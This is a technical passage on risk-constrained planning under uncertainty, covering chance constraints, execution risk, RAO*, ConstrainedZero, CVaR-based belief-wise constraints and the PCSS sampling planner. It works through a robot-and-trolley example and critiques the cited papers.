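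The unwanted event can also be going over a budget. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) studies agents that see their state but do not know the transition probabilities, and that must keep the total discounted cost within a budget with a chosen probability. This is an upper limit on the VaR of that cost. Since the constraint applies to the whole trajectory, the policy may need to depend on more than the current state.

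### Execution risk and the safe belief

The *execution risk* $\mathrm{er}^\pi(b)$ is the probability that an agent with belief $b$ that follows policy π is in an unsafe state now or enters one later. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO\**, derived it systematically for POMDPs. Let $r(b)=\sum_{s\in U}b(s)$ be the probability that the current state is unsafe. If it is, the agent has failed. If it is not, the planner should predict the future from the *safe belief*, which deletes the unsafe states and rescales the rest:

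$$b^{\text{safe}}(s)=\frac{\mathbf 1[s\notin U]\;b(s)}{1-r(b)}.$$

The deletion makes sense because a failure ends the run. Khonji, Jasour and Williams, in *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP*, explain that an agent in a risky state could not have taken its next action, so a history that continues implies that the agent has been safe up to then. Adding the two cases gives the recursion

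$$\mathrm{er}^\pi(b)=r(b)+\big(1-r(b)\big)\sum_z P(z\mid b^{\text{safe}},a)\;\mathrm{er}^\pi(\bar b^{a,z}),\qquad a=\pi(b),$$

where $\bar b^{a,z}$ is the posterior belief that follows from $b^{\text{safe}}$. At the end of the horizon, the execution risk is just $r(b)$.

Suppose the robot has to drive two metres alongside a trolley against the wall. The trolley's brake is equally likely to be on or off. The trolley stays where it is if the brake is on, but otherwise rolls into the robot with probability 0.1 during each metre. After the first metre, a microphone reports "rattle" with probability 0.8 if the brake is off and 0.2 if it is on; otherwise it reports "quiet".

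| After the first metre | "Rattle" | "Quiet" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the reading | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that a collision has happened, $r$ | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Probability that the brake is off, in the safe belief | 0.783 | 0.184 |
| Probability of a collision in the second metre, from the safe belief | 0.078 | 0.018 |
| Execution risk if the robot drives on | 0.152 | 0.038 |

In the "rattle" column, the posterior belief assigns 0.20 to a braked trolley, 0.72 to a loose one that has not moved, and 0.08 to a collision. Removing the collision and dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.92 gives a probability of 0.783 that the brake is off. This is slightly lower than the 0.80 before the removal because a drive without a collision is weak evidence that the brake works. The last row is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.078 = 0.152. Averaging the two columns gives an execution risk of 0.095 at the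 start.

Each metre has a 5% chance of a collision. Adding the two probabilities gives 10%, which double-counts the 0.5% of cases in which a loose trolley would roll out in both metres. Treating the metres as independent gives 9.75%, which is still too high because both collisions have the same cause.

Planning is simpler when the robot can see its state. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) includes a chance-constrained variant for a robot that knows its position on a map but sometimes slips sideways. It uses negative logarithms of probabilities, which turn a product along a path into a sum that a shortest-path algorithm can handle. This does not work when the state is hidden. In the trolley example, the chance of getting through the second metre depends on what the robot has heard and on its having survived the first, so that stretch of the aisle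 has no fixed probability.

The recursion unrolls into a sum over histories. For the trolley, the terms are 0.05 for the first metre, 0.036 for the second after "rattle" and 0.009 for the second after "quiet". The planner can compute each term before it chooses a plan. Each action it adds to the plan brings some reward and uses up some of the allowed risk, and it can include an action only if it also includes the actions leading up to it. Khonji and colleagues write this choice as an integer linear programme and use it to convert any chance-constrained POMDP into a constrained POMDP with an expected-cost limit, so a solver for constrained POMDPs can also solve chance-constrained ones.

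### Where the limit applies

Suppose Δ is 0.1. Driving on regardless of what the microphone reports has an execution risk of 0.095, so it satisfies the constraint at the start. If the microphone then reports "rattle", the risk rises to 0.152, but the robot still drives on although it could stop. Ho and colleagues called this pattern self-destruction in the case of costs, and here it occurs with probabilities.

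Zhitnikov and Indelman credit Santana and colleagues with a partial remedy that enforces the limit from every belief in the tree where the agent still has to act. The robot must then stop after "rattle", which leaves a risk of 0.08 there and 0.059 overall. Zhitnikov and Indelman object that this version still averages over the posterior beliefs that follow each action, and that a fixed Δ becomes harder to satisfy as the horizon grows. They add that nobody has settled how Δ should vary with depth.

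Enforcing the limit at every belief can also rule out plans that meet the original requirement. With Δ = 0.07, the plan that stops after "rattle" has an overall risk of 0.059. But the "rattle" belief already contains an 8% chance of a collision, which no later action can undo, so the stricter version forbids the first metre. Khonji and colleagues, who apply the limit only at the start, note that the method of Santana and colleagues can report no solution when a plan for the full horizon exists. Strict enforcement would have that effect, though Khonji and colleagues do not identify it as the cause.

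Replanning loosens the limit instead. If the robot is still moving after it has detected "rattle", a collision so far can be ruled out. The risk of the second metre is then 0.078, so a planner that restarts with Δ = 0.1 lets the robot drive on, contrary to the original plan. A robot that took a 10% risk at each of ten metres would fail about 65% of the time. To meet a requirement for the whole drive, a designer therefore has to deduct the risk already taken from Δ when replanning.

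A stated failure probability can also be an average over tasks. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) addresses planning for a robot whose dynamics are unknown, and its limit on the failure probability holds on average over planning problems drawn from some distribution. With a limit of 5%, the robot could fail every time on one problem in twenty and never on the others. This may suit a manufacturer with a large fleet, but it is less useful to someone who owns a single, unusually difficult warehouse.

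### Heuristic search with RAO\*

Santana and colleagues' algorithm, RAO\*, finds the best deterministic policy for a finite horizon. Many designers want a deterministic policy because users seldom trust a safety-critical system that chooses actions randomly. However, a random mixture of policies can achieve more reward, as it did under an expected-cost budget.

The search starts with the initial belief and adds only the parts of the belief tree that look promising:

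1. Take a belief that the best policy found so far can reach but that the search has not yet expanded. Add every action and every possible observation after it.
2. Give each new belief two optimistic estimates: a future reward that is never too low and a future risk that is never too high.
3. Remove actions that already break the risk limit under these estimates.
4. Carry the rewards and risks back up the tree and choose the best remaining policy again.
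5. Stop when that policy has no unexpanded beliefs left.

The optimism keeps the search from discarding a good policy by mistake. The simplest risk estimate assumes that nothing goes wrong after the next step. With that estimate, an action at belief $b$ survives only if

$$\sum_z P(z\mid b^{\text{safe}},a)\;r(\bar b^{a,z})\;\le\;\frac{\Delta-r(b)}{1-r(b)}.$$

The right-hand side is the risk still allowed after subtracting the risk at the current belief. After "rattle" with Δ = 0.1, this allowance is (0.1 − 0.08)/0.92 = 0.022. The risk of the second metre is 0.078, which exceeds the allowance, so the search removes the second metre. After "quiet", the allowance is 0.082 and the risk is 0.018, so the robot may continue.

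Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for an action to satisfy the chance constraint. Suppose Δ is 0.06 and the aisle is too narrow for the robot to stop halfway. The first metre passes the test because its own risk is 0.05, but it commits the robot to a total risk of 0.095. The planner can detect this only after computing the second metre's risk and carrying it back up. Every action that remains after pruning therefore needs a second check, which Zhitnikov and Indelman consider a significant amount of extra computation.

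The same optimism is dangerous if the search has to stop early. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives an example where the risk limit is 2/3. The search stops before expanding a state whose risk is estimated at 0 by the simple method, and the policy it favours has a true risk of 3/4. A planner that can be interrupted at any moment needs an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk instead, and the paper proposes a Monte Carlo planner that uses such bounds.

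The speed of RAO\* depends on its heuristics. *Vulcan* (2018), which presents a Monte Carlo planner for fully observed problems, states that RAO\* solves very large problems rapidly with good heuristics. Such heuristics are difficult to write for an unfamiliar environment. In the worst case, RAO\* recomputes its policy after every addition to the tree and eventually enumerates all policies.

Santana and colleagues tested RAO\* on restoring a power supply and on autonomous science agents. *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles* later introduced an iterative version for self-driving cars. It prepares a library of manoeuvres in advance, so that the car can look up a sequence within the risk limit as traffic changes. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) notes that an application of RAO\* to self-driving assumed a known distribution over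 the other vehicles' actions. That is a large assumption, because the planner bounds the probability of failure as calculated from its model.

### Learning the failure probability

RAO\* has to enumerate the observations, which is impossible for a sensor with continuous readings. Zhitnikov and Indelman extend its test to such sensors by reweighting sampled observations. ConstrainedZero, a planner by Moss and colleagues, replaces the hand-written heuristics with a neural network. Like the game-playing program AlphaZero, it trains the network on data from tree search, then uses the network to guide the next search.

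The network receives a summary of the belief, such as its mean and standard deviation, and returns three estimates: the future reward, a probability for each action, and the probability of failure. To train the last of these, Moss and colleagues run complete episodes and label each belief along the way with 1 if a failure occurs from that point on and 0 if not. During planning, the search computes the immediate failure probability $p$ of an action, asks the network for the failure probability $p'$ of the next belief, and combines them as

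$$p+(1-p)\,p'.$$

It averages this number over repeated visits to get the action's estimated risk, and chooses among the actions whose estimate is below a threshold.

The formula has the same form as the earlier recursion, but $p'$ comes from the ordinary posterior belief instead of the safe one. Moss and colleagues justify this by assuming that immediate and later failures are independent. For the trolley, the assumption gives the 9.75% found above instead of 9.5%. The error can be larger. If a hidden fault with probability 0.1 would cause a failure at both of two steps, the true risk is 0.1 but the formula gives 0.19. Such overestimates make the planner too cautious. Moss and colleagues also allow a weight below 1 on the later term, which lowers the estimate.

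A fixed threshold rules out every action when all their estimated risks exceed it, which often happens with a poorly trained network. ConstrainedZero therefore keeps a separate threshold for each belief, starting at Δ. Whenever an action's estimated risk exceeds the threshold, the threshold rises by a small step times 1 − Δ; otherwise it falls by the same step times Δ. With Δ = 0.01, one rise cancels 99 falls. The algorithm also keeps the threshold at or above the lowest estimated risk at that belief, so at least one action always qualifies.

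This rule comes from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method with a convergence guarantee. The guarantee is that the threshold settles where a fraction Δ of the search's own estimates exceed it, which is not the same as the agent failing with probability Δ. The threshold used for choosing actions also never drops below Δ, so adaptation can only relax the limit. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that results may deviate from the target when the estimates are approximate.

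The planner was tested on three problems. In LightDark, an agent on a line sees its position clearly only near a light and must stop at the origin; stopping anywhere else is a failure. In the second, an aircraft must avoid another aircraft while giving as few alerts as possible. In the third, an agent chooses where to drill and how fast to inject carbon dioxide underground, and any leak is a failure. Each cell in the table gives the share of 100 runs that failed, followed by the average return.

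| Version | LightDark, Δ = 0.01 | Aircraft, Δ = 0.01 | Carbon storage, Δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ConstrainedZero | 1%, 13.07 | 0%, −0.74 | 5%, 2.62 |
| Fixed threshold | 66%, 27.47 | 3%, −1.00 | 69%, 6.18 |
| Search without the network | 1%, 1.86 | 32%, 0.00 | 100%, 6.87 |
| Network's policy without search | 1%, 12.88 | 0%, −0.86 | 6%, 2.45 |

The second row is surprising because a rigid limit led to far more failures than a flexible one. Moss and colleagues argue that this happened because a fixed threshold does not adjust to the outcomes of the agent's actions. The selection rule may also contribute. It multiplies an action's score by zero if the action breaks the limit, so when every action breaks it, all the scores tie at zero and the limit has no effect on the choice.

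Most of the performance comes from the training. The aircraft problem is the only one where adding the search improves the return by clearly more than the standard errors. One failure in 100 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of about 5%, so these experiments cannot confirm that the rate meets a target of 1%, let alone the far smaller probabilities that aviation requires.

On LightDark, Moss and colleagues also compared ConstrainedZero with its predecessor, BetaZero, which subtracts a penalty for failures, using penalties from 10 to 1,000. ConstrainedZero did better than the whole range of trade-offs those penalties produced, and it needed no penalty sweep. Its adaptation step size still has to be tuned, though. Larger steps gave higher returns and riskier behaviour, and the reported results use a step of 0.00001.

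### Failure as a yes-or-no event

A chance constraint requires a sharp line between safe and unsafe states. Pariente and Indelman give this as a reason to apply CVaR to the cost itself, which depends on both how likely the dangerous states are and how bad they are. Moss and colleagues' benchmarks illustrate the problem. In the aircraft task, a failure means passing within 50 metres vertically, so a direct hit counts the same as a miss by 49 metres, while a miss by 51 metres counts as safe. In the carbon task, a trace of escaped gas and a major leak count as the same failure.

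Sometimes the designer wants to treat all failures alike. If any contact with a person is unacceptable, there is little point in grading contacts by severity. When severity matters, the designer can set several limits, for example 5% for any contact and 0.1% for a collision that causes damage. Each extra limit needs its own line and its own Δ, and outcomes between two lines still count as equal. CVaR of the distance to safe space, which Zhitnikov and Indelman recommend, does not need these extra lines.

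If a cost of 30 or more counts as a failure, the ten particles used earlier give a failure probability of 0.2, whether the worst particle has a cost of 50 or 500.

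## Requiring every likely future belief to pass a test

A chance constraint pools the risk from all future beliefs and compares the total with one limit. Zhitnikov and Indelman apply a limit to the beliefs themselves, and then limit how often a sequence of beliefs may fail it. The agent still maximises expected reward, but its policy π must satisfy

$$P\big(c(b_{0:L};\phi,\delta)=1\,\big|\,b_0,\pi\big)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon .$$

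Here $b_{0:L}$ is the sequence of beliefs from now to the horizon, and $c$ is 1 if the sequence passes an inner test and 0 if it fails. The test uses a belief-dependent operator φ, for which larger values are safer, and a threshold δ. The probability is over future observations because, once the policy is fixed, they determine which beliefs the agent will hold. The constraint's full name is "probabilistic belief-dependent constraint", or *belief-wise constraint* for short.

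The inner test has two forms. The per-belief form requires every belief in the sequence to reach the threshold:

$$c=\prod_{t=0}^{L}\mathbf 1[\phi(b_t)\ge\delta].$$

The cumulative form applies the threshold to a sum, so a good step can make up for a bad one:

$$c=\mathbf 1\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\phi(b_t,b_{t+1})>\delta\Big].$$

Zhitnikov and Indelman intend the per-belief form for safety and the cumulative form for exploration.

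In the example of the robot driving alongside a trolley whose brake may be off, the readings "rattle" and "quiet" are equally likely after the first metre. The probability that no collision has happened is 0.92 after "rattle" and 0.98 after "quiet". If φ is the probability of being safe, both beliefs pass when δ is 0.9. When δ is 0.95, only the "quiet" belief passes, so the plan is acceptable only if ε is at least 0.5. A chance constraint with a 5% limit for this metre would accept the plan, because the two probabilities average exactly 0.95.

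With ε = 0, every belief the plan can lead to must pass the test. The constraint then also holds from each later belief in the tree, so a robot that rechecks the plan halfway through will still find it acceptable. In the tunnel example of Ho and colleagues, the rover enters after a reading has raised the chance of rocks to 80%. A test that requires a 70% chance of clear ground would rule out this plan for any ε smaller than the probability of the reading.

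A positive ε weakens this protection. If ε is 0.1 and a reading with probability 0.1 leads only to sequences that fail, a plan can satisfy the constraint at the start but be certain to fail after that reading. The outer requirement also treats a belief that just misses the threshold the same as one under which a crash is certain. In the per-belief form, the requirement is in effect a VaR limit, with tail fraction ε, on the worst score in the sequence.

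### What the test can measure

The simplest operator is the probability of being safe, which is an average over the states in the belief. A related operator is the probability of being at the goal, for which Zhitnikov and Indelman use the cumulative form and set φ to zero at every step except the last. The robot must then have a probability of at least 1 − ε of finishing with a belief that assigns enough probability to the goal.

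Another operator is information gain, the fall in entropy. A robot that only maximises information gain always has a best action, so it keeps exploring even when there is almost nothing left to learn. With a cumulative constraint, the designer can instead require a worthwhile gain, and the robot stops exploring when no plan is likely enough to achieve it. Zhitnikov and Indelman develop this use in *Simplified Continuous High-Dimensional Belief Space Planning With Adaptive Probabilistic Belief-Dependent Constraints*.

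For example, the robot's initial belief that the trolley is in its lane with probability 0.2 has an entropy of 0.72 bits. After it moves one metre, a "free" reading lowers the entropy to 0.40, a gain of 0.32 bits, while a "blocked" reading raises it to 0.98, a loss of 0.26. If the designer requires a gain of more than 0.3 bits, the reading meets the requirement with probability 0.644. The robot may therefore take the reading if ε is 0.4 but not if it is 0.1. The average gain of 0.11 bits does not show how often the reading meets the requirement. Over a longer plan, the gains add up to the initial entropy minus the final entropy, so the robot may become less certain along the way as long as it ends up certain enough.

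### CVaR of the distance to the safe region

To measure how serious a collision would be, Zhitnikov and Indelman use the distance from the robot's position $x$ to the region $Y$ that is clear of an obstacle:

$$\mathrm{dist}(x,Y)=\min_{y\in Y}\lVert x-y\rVert .$$

This is zero when the robot is clear of the obstacle, and otherwise it is the depth of the overlap. The test is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mathrm{dist}(x,Y)\big)\le\kappa,\qquad x\sim b,$$

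where κ is the largest permitted CVaR. If there are several obstacles, the belief has to pass a separate test for each. Zhitnikov and Indelman note that an earlier method applied CVaR in this way to obstacles that move at random, but assumed that the robot knows its own state. In a POMDP, the distribution describes what the robot believes about its own position.

Equation 10 in their paper has a sign error. The inner test needs an operator for which larger is safer, so they set φ to minus the CVaR. The threshold should change sign too, giving −CVaR ≥ −κ, but the equation has −CVaR ≥ δ, even though the text just before it requires CVaR ≤ δ. If δ is positive, no belief can satisfy the equation as written, because a distance is never negative. The error remains in a revised version of the paper in Zhitnikov's doctoral thesis, *Simplification for Efficient Decision Making Under Uncertainty with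 General Distributions* (2024).

Two beliefs can both have a 5% probability of collision but differ in its depth, with the robot 10 cm inside the obstacle in one and 100 cm in the other. At α = 0.1, the CVaR is the average depth over the worst tenth of each belief, which consists of the 5% with a collision and another 5% without one. This gives (0.05 × 10 + 0.05 × 0)/0.1 = 5 cm for the shallow belief and 50 cm for the deep one. A CVaR limit of 20 cm therefore accepts the first and rejects the second, while a test on the probability of being safe treats them the same, because that probability is 0.95 for both.

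Zhitnikov and Indelman's written definitions of CVaR do not give these values. The 2023 paper defines CVaR as the average of the distances at or above VaR, and the revision averages only those strictly above it. VaR is zero for both beliefs, because 95% of the states have a distance of zero.

| Definition, at α = 0.1 | Shallow belief | Deep belief |
|---|---|---|
| Average of distances at or above VaR (2023) | 0.5 cm | 5 cm |
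| Average of distances above VaR (2024) | 10 cm | 100 cm |
| Average over the worst tenth of the belief | 5 cm | 50 cm |

The values in the first row are the expected distances, so they include no risk aversion. Those in the second are the average depths given a collision, and they would be the same if the probability of collision were 0.1% instead of 5%. Anyone implementing the test should use the worst-fraction definition or Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula, which both handle the jump at zero correctly.

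Depth is also only a proxy for harm. A real robot stops at the surface of a solid wall, so an overlap of 100 cm measures how far the planned position is from a possible one, not the damage. A designer who has an estimate of damage for each state can use it instead of distance in the same test.

### What a CVaR limit implies about probability

If every failure has the same cost, CVaR adds nothing to a limit on the probability of failure. Let the cost be 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. For a trial threshold $w$ between 0 and 1, the expression in the minimisation formula is

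$$w+\frac{p}{\alpha}(1-w).$$

This is a straight line in $w$, so its minimum is at one of the ends. It equals $p/\alpha$ at $w=0$ and 1 at $w=1$, and values of $w$ outside this range do no better. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\Big(1,\frac{p}{\alpha}\Big).$$

For any κ below 1, the test CVaR ≤ κ is the same as $p\le\alpha\kappa$, so CVaR only helps when some failures are worse than others. With α = 0.1 and κ = 0.5, for instance, the test limits the probability of failure to 5%.

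When severity does vary, a CVaR limit contains a probability limit. All outcomes in the worst fraction α cost at least VaR, so their average, CVaR, cannot be below VaR. If CVaR is at most κ, then VaR is too, and so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)\le\kappa\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(X>\kappa)\le\alpha.$$

The converse is false. The deep belief gives a 5% probability of exceeding 20 cm, which is below α = 0.1, but its CVaR is 50 cm.

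For costs that are never negative, such as distances, the limit on probability gets stricter as the cost rises. Let $q$ be the probability of a cost of at least $d$, where $d > \kappa$. These outcomes must make up less than the whole tail, since otherwise CVaR would be at least $d$ and so exceed κ. They contribute at least $qd/\alpha$ to CVaR, so $q\le\alpha\kappa/d$. With α = 0.1 and κ = 20 cm, the probability of being a metre or more inside the obstacle is at most 2%.

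The CVaR test does not limit the probability of contact itself. If the robot is certain to be 5 cm inside an obstacle, CVaR is 5 cm, the same as for the belief with a 5% chance of being 10 cm inside. Any positive κ therefore permits a collision that is certain to happen, if it is shallow enough. Setting κ to zero rules out contact in every state that has positive probability under the belief, which is usually too strict. A designer who wants to limit the probability of contact as well as its depth can require each belief to pass both a CVaR test and a test on the probability of being safe.

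The outer requirement loosens these guarantees a little. At any step, a failing belief may put all its probability on depths greater than κ, while a passing belief puts at most α there. The probability of a depth greater than κ at that step is therefore at most ε + (1 − ε)α. For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this bound is 14.5%.

### Averaging over future beliefs

Zhitnikov and Indelman mainly criticize chance constraints for averaging over future beliefs. In their example, an action can lead to three equally likely observations, and the resulting beliefs give the robot probabilities of 0.1, 1 and 1 of being safe. The average is 0.7, so the action satisfies a chance constraint that requires a 70% probability of safety. Yet one observation in three leaves the robot 90% likely to be in an unsafe state. A belief-wise constraint with δ = 0.7 rejects the action unless ε is at least one third.

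This is a real difference, but it does not show that the chance constraint leaves out any risk. The action fails 30% of the time, exactly as often as the designer allowed. Another action that leads to a belief of 0.7 after all three observations would also fail 30% of the time, but it would satisfy the belief-wise constraint. The two actions crash the robot equally often and differ in what it would know afterwards. This is also why better sensing can make a plan fail the test. By the time the robot holds the belief of 0.1, it has already entered the state in question, and no later action can undo that.

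Zhitnikov and Indelman give a better argument for testing each belief in their later work on anytime planning. They object that a constraint applied only at the root can lead to the inconsistency described earlier, in which a robot plans actions that it rejects when it replans. A belief-wise constraint with ε = 0 avoids this inconsistency, as do the recursive constraints of Ho and colleagues.

The criticism has also softened over time. In the thesis, Zhitnikov uses the example against a constraint that limits the probability of failure separately at each step, and calls averaging over future beliefs "also a viable possibility". The anytime planner brings the average back as an additional test, checking the predicted belief, after the action but before the observation, as well as the posterior beliefs. The predicted probability of safety is the average of the posterior ones, so if it falls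 below δ, at least one posterior must fail too. Zhitnikov and Indelman add this check because a planner samples only some of the possible observations, while the prediction accounts for all of them. The added check would not catch the belief of 0.1 in their example, where the prediction is exactly 0.7, so the posterior test is still necessary.

The effect of averaging is clearest when the robot commits to a fixed sequence of actions. Observations then do not affect what it does, and Zhitnikov shows that they cancel out of the chance constraint. A robot that must drive both metres past the trolley has a 9.5% risk of collision with or without its microphone. The belief-wise test still depends on the microphone, because its readings change what the robot believes along the way.

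### Longer horizons

The second criticism is that a chance constraint becomes harder to satisfy as the horizon grows. The probability of staying safe throughout is the product of the probabilities of staying safe at each step, given safety so far. If each of these is 0.98, the product is 0.904 after five steps and 0.886 after six, so a plan that meets a 90% requirement over five steps fails it over six. Zhitnikov and Indelman point out that each belief must therefore exceed a higher threshold that the designer never sees. Their own constraint keeps the same δ at every step, which they count as an advantage.

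The chance constraint tightens as the drive gets longer because it limits the total probability of failure, and a longer drive gives the robot more opportunities to fail. The belief-wise constraint can keep a fixed threshold only because it doesn't limit that total. Ten beliefs that are each safe with probability 0.9 all pass a 0.9 test, but if the steps are independent, the robot fails about 65% of the time, as in the earlier ten-metre drive.

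A designer who cares about the whole drive would have to raise δ as the horizon grows, which brings back the same tightening. To keep total failure to 10% over ten independent steps, δ must be about 0.9895. Without assuming independence, one can add up the limits on failure at each step. For a robot that starts in a safe state, this gives

$$P(\text{failure at any of } L \text{ steps})\le\varepsilon+L(1-\delta),$$

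so δ = 0.99 and ε = 0 are enough.

Another solution is to change the transition model so that a robot that has collided stays in an unsafe state. The final belief then includes all earlier collisions, and a test on that belief with δ = 0.9 and ε = 0 limits the total probability of failure to 10%. If the robot beside the trolley drives on after "rattle", the predicted probability that it has collided by the end of the second metre is its execution risk, 0.152. This exceeds 10%, so at least one of the beliefs after the next reading must fail a 0.9 test. This version of the constraint also becomes stricter as the horizon grows, as it should.

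Zhitnikov and Indelman propose scaling the chance constraint's threshold with the horizon to make their comparison fair. This scaling is reasonable if the designer wants a limit on risk per step. The summary of differences in Zhitnikov's thesis no longer includes the criticism about the horizon.

### Different observations for rewards and risk

The third criticism concerns which belief the planner uses to predict its next observation. It uses the ordinary belief for rewards and the safe belief for a chance constraint. After "rattle", the probability that the brake is off is 0.80 under the ordinary belief and 0.783 under the safe one. If the trolley rattles just as often after a collision, the probability of hearing "rattle" again is 0.68 under the ordinary belief and 0.67 under the safe one.

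The gap is small here but grows with the probability of collision and the length of the plan. A planner that samples observations must therefore build two belief trees, or build one and reweight the samples. Zhitnikov adds that RAO\* accounts for the different observation probabilities but not for the different beliefs. In the original belief-wise constraint, rewards and risk use the same beliefs and observations, which makes planning simpler and, in the authors' tests, faster.

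The mismatch has a good reason, though, since the safe belief reflects that a failure ends the run. If the reward also stops at the first failure, the planner can calculate both the reward and the constraint from safe beliefs, and the mismatch disappears. The original belief-wise constraint avoids the mismatch by carrying the unsafe states forward, as though the robot could collide and then continue. A simulated robot may even drive through an obstacle and count as safe again on the other side. Zhitnikov and Indelman acknowledge that leaving out such trajectories is an advantage of the chance constraint.

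They later adopted this feature themselves in their anytime planner, which deletes unsafe particles before predicting the next step. Its safety test and its reward therefore use different observation probabilities, as in a chance constraint. In one of their mapping experiments, a version without this deletion rejected every action, including staying still. If every particle is unsafe, deletion leaves no safe belief, and Zhitnikov recommends the original constraint in that case.

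With ε = 0, every belief must pass the test regardless of its probability, so the planner only has to determine which observations are possible. The anytime planner therefore never has to calculate the weights, provided that every observation has nonzero probability in every state. A chance constraint requires the weights because it averages over the observations.

### The chance constraint as a special case

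Zhitnikov shows in the thesis that, for policies that respond to observations, the chance constraint is a belief-wise constraint. Its operator is the probability that the agent stays safe from the current belief to the horizon, or one minus the agent's execution risk. Setting ε to zero, the root threshold to 1 − Δ and all later thresholds to zero gives the ordinary chance constraint. Positive thresholds at later beliefs give the stricter version, which applies at every belief where the agent still has an action to take.

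This makes the disagreement more about which operator to test than about the type of constraint. The probability of being safe and the CVaR of distance describe the state the robot is in when it holds a belief. Execution risk describes what will happen if the robot continues, which is more useful if it can still stop, but the planner has to expand all the beliefs that follow to calculate it. The CVaR of distance requires only the particles in the current belief. Pariente and Indelman also apply CVaR within a single belief, but as the cost to minimise, so a belief slightly over a limit is slightly worse instead of unacceptable.

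## Checking belief constraints during planning

A belief-wise constraint covers every sequence of observations that the robot could receive. If the sensor has continuous readings, there are infinitely many such sequences, so a planner samples some of them and requires a large enough fraction to pass:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon .$$

Here $m$ is the number of sampled sequences, and $c_i$ is 1 if the beliefs along sequence $i$ pass the inner test and 0 if they fail. Each sequence requires a chain of particle-filter updates, so checking all of them is slow. Zhitnikov and Indelman therefore stop as soon as the remaining sequences can no longer change the answer.

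### Accepting or rejecting a plan early

Suppose the planner has sampled $n$ of the $m$ sequences, of which $s$ passed and $f=n-s$ failed. If all the remaining sequences fail, the final passing fraction will be $s/m$. If they all pass, it will be $1-f/m$. Therefore

$$\frac{s}{m}\ \le\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i\ \le\ 1-\frac{f}{m}.$$

Each new sequence moves one of these bounds by $1/m$ and leaves the other where it was. The planner can accept the plan once the lower bound reaches $1-\varepsilon$, and reject it once the upper bound falls below $1-\varepsilon$. The numbers of passes and failures this takes are

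$$n_{\text{accept}}=\lceil m(1-\varepsilon)\rceil,\qquad n_{\text{reject}}=\lfloor m\varepsilon\rfloor+1 .$$

With $m=100$ and ε = 0.1, the planner accepts after 90 passes and rejects after 11 failures. Ten failures are not enough to reject, because the other 90 sequences could all pass, which would meet the required 90%. Zhitnikov and Indelman's paper states the bounds correctly but gives the rejection count as $\lfloor m\varepsilon\rfloor$, which is one too low. With ε = 0, a planner using that count would reject every plan before drawing a sample.

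The method saves much more time on bad plans than on good ones. Accepting a plan takes at least 90 samples, so the method saves at most ten samples on a plan it accepts. A plan that fails half the time reaches 11 failures after about 22 samples, and one that fails a fifth of the time reaches 11 after about 55.

In a belief tree, one failing belief can make many sequences fail. If the planner looks two steps ahead and samples ten observations after each action, there are 100 sequences, and each belief one step ahead belongs to ten of them. When such a belief fails a per-belief test, all ten sequences fail. The plan can still be accepted, but only if every other sequence passes. With the paper's count of ten, the planner would reject the plan immediately.

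Stopping early always gives the same verdict as checking all $m$ samples, but that verdict can still be wrong about the true probability. A plan whose sequences pass only 88% of the time will get 90 or more passes out of 100 independent samples about one time in three. A planner that compares many plans is therefore likely to accept some that break the constraint.

### Pruning when ε is zero

When ε is zero, the planner can reject a plan as soon as one sequence fails, but it must check that all $m$ sequences pass before accepting the plan. Zhitnikov and Indelman prove that, in this case, the per-belief form of the sampled constraint holds if and only if every sampled belief satisfies $\phi(b)\ge\delta$.

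This holds because each $c_i$ is a product of zeros and ones, with one factor for each belief in the sequence. If every belief passes, every $c_i$ is 1 and so is their average. If any belief fails, its sequence has $c_i=0$, so the average is at most $1-1/m$, which is below the required 1.

The planner must prune any action that leads to a failing sampled belief, because no plan that uses that action can satisfy the sampled constraint. Any complete plan that remains after this pruning satisfies the constraint, so it doesn't need the second check that RAO\* requires.

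This theorem's guarantee covers only the sampled tree, not the true decision problem. Even if 100 independent sequences all pass, the true failure probability could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. The sequences in a tree are not independent, because they share their early beliefs. If the planner samples ten observations at the first step, it tests only ten beliefs there, and even if all ten pass, the failure probability could be as high as 26% at the same confidence level.

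### PCSS and the chance-constrained baselines

Zhitnikov and Indelman build this pruning into PCSS, short for probabilistically constrained sparse sampling. It searches a tree with a fixed number of sampled observations per action. At each belief, it goes through the actions in turn:

1. Predict the belief after the action.
2. Draw a state from the prediction and an observation from that state, then update the belief with the particle filter.
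3. If the new belief scores below δ, discard the action and move on to the next.
4. Otherwise, plan from the new belief in the same way with one step fewer, and add the result to the action's average value.
5. After the last observation, keep the action if its average is the best so far.

If every action at a belief fails, the belief gets a value of minus infinity. Any action that can lead there then also has an average value of minus infinity, so the robot avoids dead ends without an extra rule.

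For comparison, they wrote CCSS-IS, which applies a chance constraint with the same kind of search. It keeps two versions of each belief, an ordinary one for the reward and one derived from the safe belief for the constraint. It draws observations using the ordinary belief and corrects for this with importance weights:

$$w(z)\ \propto\ \frac{P(z\mid b^{\text{safe}},a)}{P(z\mid b,a)} .$$

In the example of the trolley with the doubtful brake, the probability of hearing a second "rattle" is 0.68 under the ordinary belief and 0.67 under the safe one. The weight is 0.67/0.68 ≈ 0.99 for "rattle" and 0.33/0.32 ≈ 1.03 for "quiet". The weight is always finite, because any reading that is possible under the safe belief is also possible under the ordinary one. Calculating it is slow because the planner has to evaluate the sensor model for all the particles. CCSS-IS has to check the chance constraint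 a second time on the way back up the tree.

A faster version, FastCCSS, drops the weights and uses the safe beliefs for the reward as well. This changes the objective slightly, because later rewards leave out the states in which the robot has already crashed. Zhitnikov and Indelman argue that the change is small when δ is close to 1, but their analysis covers only two steps and assumes that the robot receives the most likely observation.

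### Navigation and target tracking

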